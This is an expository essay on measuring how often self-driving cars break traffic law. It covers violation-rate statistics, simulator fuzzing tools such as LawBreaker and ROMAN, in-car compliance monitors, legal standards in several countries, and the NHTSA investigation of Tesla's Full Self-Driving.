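A car could drive a million miles on freeways without meeting a stopped school bus, and its clean record would be no evidence of how it treats one. The useful figure for each legal duty is

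$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{violations of the duty}}{\text{encounters in which the duty applied}}.$$

Testers should also count how often the robot needlessly refuses to act, since a car that never drives breaks no traffic rules. They should report this rate alongside the rate of violations, because a designer can usually lower one by raising the other, for instance by changing how probable it must be that an officer is present before the car stops.

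Violations also differ in severity. Manas and colleagues point out that temporal logic can measure how far a car broke a rule as well as whether it did. A car doing 85 km/h under an 80 km/h limit breaks the rule by 5 km/h. But to combine that with another car's two-metre overshoot of a stop line, someone must decide how much each matters.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ROMAN*, a method for testing driving software, have a language model make that decision. It scores each kind of violation from 0 to 4 for severity, $S$, and for how often it occurs in real driving, $O$. Its weight is then

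$$w = \frac{S \times O}{4}.$$

A rare but deadly violation with $S = 4$ and $O = 1$ has a weight of 1, while a common, moderate one with $S = 2$ and $O = 3$ has a weight of 1.5. Testers can use this ranking to decide what to look for first, but it would be a poor way to judge a violation a robot has already committed, because rarity doesn't make driving the wrong way along a motorway any less serious.

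### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot goes through $n$ independent encounters without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 clean encounters, the bound is about 0.1%. With a single violation among the 3,000, it rises to about 0.16%.

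A violation rate of 0.1% may still be too high for a large fleet. If the fleet met 10,000 stopped school buses a week, it would pass ten of them illegally. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million encounters without a violation. For a rare condition, such as an officer directing traffic, even 3,000 encounters are hard to collect.

The encounters must also be independent. Driving past the same bus stop 3,000 times in good weather doesn't show how the car behaves in the rain or on another street. If the encounters came in groups of ten, and all ten in a group always had the same outcome, the record would contain only 300 independent results, and the bound would be 1%.

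A software update resets this evidence, because it was collected with a program that no longer drives the car. Even a change that seems unrelated to a duty can affect how the car performs it, as Waymo's new prediction software did at school buses. After each update, a company can easily rerun its recorded scenes through the new perception software and the reasoner, and simulate the whole car. It still needs new encounters on the road to find what the recordings and simulations omit. A company that updates its cars every month might never collect 3,000 encounters of a rare kind with any one version.

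### Searching for violations in a simulator

Testers can generate difficult scenes instead of waiting for them to occur. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches a simulator for situations in which a self-driving car breaks the law. It uses *fuzzing*, which means automatically generating many test cases to make software fail.

The program starts from traffic laws written in temporal logic and lists the different ways of breaking each one. For every simulated drive, it calculates how close the car came to each violation. For a speed limit of 80 km/h, the score is the car's highest speed minus 80, so a drive that peaks at 75 scores −5 and one that peaks at 85 scores 5, which is a violation. The program keeps the highest-scoring scenarios, recombines them, and makes small changes such as moving another vehicle or adding fog. One search starts with 20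 scenarios and runs for 20 further generations, for a total of 420 test drives.

Sun and colleagues tested Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, against 24 Chinese traffic laws. Apollo broke 14 of them, and 173 of the test cases caused accidents. In one case, it reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In another, it hit a large turning vehicle while overtaking because it misjudged the distance between them.

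Apollo's perception software was still under development, so Sun and colleagues gave the car the true positions of the obstacles around it. Failing to detect another vehicle therefore can't explain these violations. This is a useful variant of the staged test in which the whole robot runs on correct facts, and Apollo still broke the law.

Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo and found that the newer one, 6.0, broke more laws and had more accidents than 5.0. They explain that 6.0 used a deep-learning model and drove more aggressively. A regulator who had relied on the results for 5.0 would have been too optimistic about 6.0.

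Some of the violations LawBreaker reports may not be illegal. The Chinese provision on green lights allows vehicles to pass but doesn't require them to, while LawBreaker's formula counts a car with a clear path as breaking the law if it doesn't start moving within two time steps. Such delays are worth finding, but they belong in a separate count of needless refusals. The search also left out laws that were too vague to encode, such as a priority rule for mountain roads, and laws that the simulator couldn't represent, such as those on arrow-shaped traffic lights.

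The search was only slightly better than generating scenarios at random. In a T-junction scenario, it found an average of 25 of the 82 possible violations per run, while random generation found about 21.

Later programs search more effectively. ROMAN, which uses a neural network to compose scenarios in which several vehicles interact, produced violations of all 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law that Chi and colleagues tested. At intersections of two-way roads, LawBreaker missed 8 of these clauses and ABLE, another later program, missed 3. High-risk violations made up 18.25% of ROMAN's results at these intersections, compared with 15.5% for ABLE and 1.75% for LawBreaker.

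Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, use language models to turn the text of traffic laws into scenarios. Their program, SLaFE, groups laws that a car would break in the same place. For example, running a yellow light and running a red one both happen at the stop line, so a scenario that nearly produces one violation is a good starting point for the other. SLaFE made Apollo commit all ten types of violation they tested, taking 5.1 minutes each on average. The best earlier program, VioHawk, produced nine and averaged 9.0 minutes, and none of the others produced more than three.

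Another recent program, EVITA, tests how autonomous vehicles interact. According to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it found more red-light, stop-sign and speeding violations in Apollo than an earlier program, DoppelTest, though the difference for stop signs was small.

These figures measure how well the programs search. We can't use them to estimate how often a car would break the law on the road, because the programs look for the hardest situations. A violation in a simulator gives engineers something specific to investigate. If a search finds no violation, the car may obey the law, or the search may have missed a situation in which it doesn't.

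### Monitors in the car

A monitor can check for violations while the car drives. Jian and colleagues installed one in the boot of each car at a national competition in China, where 20 self-driving systems from research institutions drove through 15 difficult urban scenarios. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic. The monitor received the paths of the car and the virtual road users and compared them with requirements derived from traffic law. Experts checked its results and found them accurate.

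More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crossings. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects, without recording who has priority. Seventeen systems (85%) crossed lane markings illegally. The markings were on the real road, so a system may have failed to detect a line or detected it and crossed anyway. These figures are shares of systems that committed a violation at least once, in scenarios designed to provoke one, so they are not rates per encounter.

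The monitor received the exact paths of the virtual road users, so it did not have to detect them. A monitor on a public road needs sensors, and if it uses the car's own perception software, it will miss whatever the car misses.

Suppose a car fails to recognise a school bus's signals in 1% of encounters and drives past each time. In 3,000 encounters, it commits about 30 violations. A monitor that relies on the car's perception finds no active signals in those 30 cases and reports no violations. The company could then calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, when the true rate is 1%. The monitor can still catch a car that recognises the signals and moves off anyway.

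To find the other violations, a monitor needs a source of facts that fails in different ways. Cameras on school buses in Austin provided one. A monitor could also review the drive afterwards, using images recorded after the car made its decision. A stop arm hidden from the side street may be visible in images taken as the car drives alongside the bus. Those images would show that the car broke the rule, but not that it could have known in time.

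### Absolute duties and acceptable risks

Whether a violation rate of 0.1% is good enough depends on the legal standard, and lawmakers have chosen different ones.

UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to be able to obey by itself the traffic rules that apply to driving. If such a car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself to a state of minimal risk, normally by stopping in the safest place available with its hazard lights on. It then suggests possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation. This procedure starts only if the car recognises that driving on would be illegal.

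Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally. It defines travelling "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, but does not give a number for that risk. The Act also requires the government to draw up safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, though a safe car can still commit an infraction such as blocking a junction.

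Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. Before then, they had no one to ticket because the car had no driver. The notices go to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

An absolute duty is easy to enforce after the event, since one filmed violation shows a breach, but testers can't verify compliance in advance. However many encounters a car handles without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate stays above zero. An authority that approves a car under an absolute duty therefore has to accept limited evidence, and so tolerates some risk without stating it. Britain's standard at least makes that tolerance explicit, and testers can check a rate once somebody has chosen it.

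Each important duty needs its own limit on how often a car violates it, rather than one overall rate. A car passes far more traffic lights than stopped school buses, so it could have an excellent average while passing every bus illegally. Companies may also treat an acceptable rate as permission to break the law that often. A regulator could prevent this by using the rates only to decide which cars may drive, while still penalising each violation, much as a driving licence doesn't excuse anyone from a fine.

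### The federal investigation of Tesla

The largest current investigation of traffic violations by driving software covers about 2.88 million Tesla vehicles with Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. NHTSA (2025) opened it on 7 October 2025 after 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries.

Most reports describe a car either entering an intersection on red or moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla entered an intersection on red. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely first. They may have recognised the light and then misjudged when they could go, or they may have stopped for another reason. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Repeated failures in one place suggest that the layout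 triggers a fault, and they show why encounters there would not count as independent.

The driver of such a car remains legally responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the software acts so unexpectedly that an attentive driver can't intervene in time. Supervision also hides some of the software's mistakes, because a driver who brakes in time prevents the violation and may never report the mistake.

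On 3 December, when it had 62 complaints, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a list of questions. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the software classified the traffic lights, signs and lane markings, whether that classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the software planned to do. With these answers, investigators could distinguish a car that mistook red for green from one that recognised the red light and drove on, as in the staged test. NHTSA also asked which software version each car was running and how Tesla had changed the software since, so it can avoid mixing evidence from different versions.

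Tesla must report miles, days and the number of times drivers started their cars, but not how many red lights the software encountered. Investigators could calculate violations per mile from these figures, but they would need another source to work out what share of red lights the software runs.

NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for Tesla's answer from 19 January to 23 February after the company said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. A keyword search had returned many records unrelated to traffic violations. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that many drivers in the accidents said the car had given no warning.

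The investigation still appears to be open. In March 2026, Electrek described it as one of three federal inquiries into the software, and in October La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the red-light and wrong-lane incidents among Tesla's regulatory problems. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation of how the software handles poor visibility to an engineering analysis, which is a later stage.

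On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The file contains four incidents and no crashes. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, expects NHTSA to decide by about 21 January 2027 whether to investigate. NHTSA estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles, but Lambert suspects that this includes taxis not yet in service. Even an exact fleet size would not give a violation rate, which requires the number of active school zones the taxis drove through.
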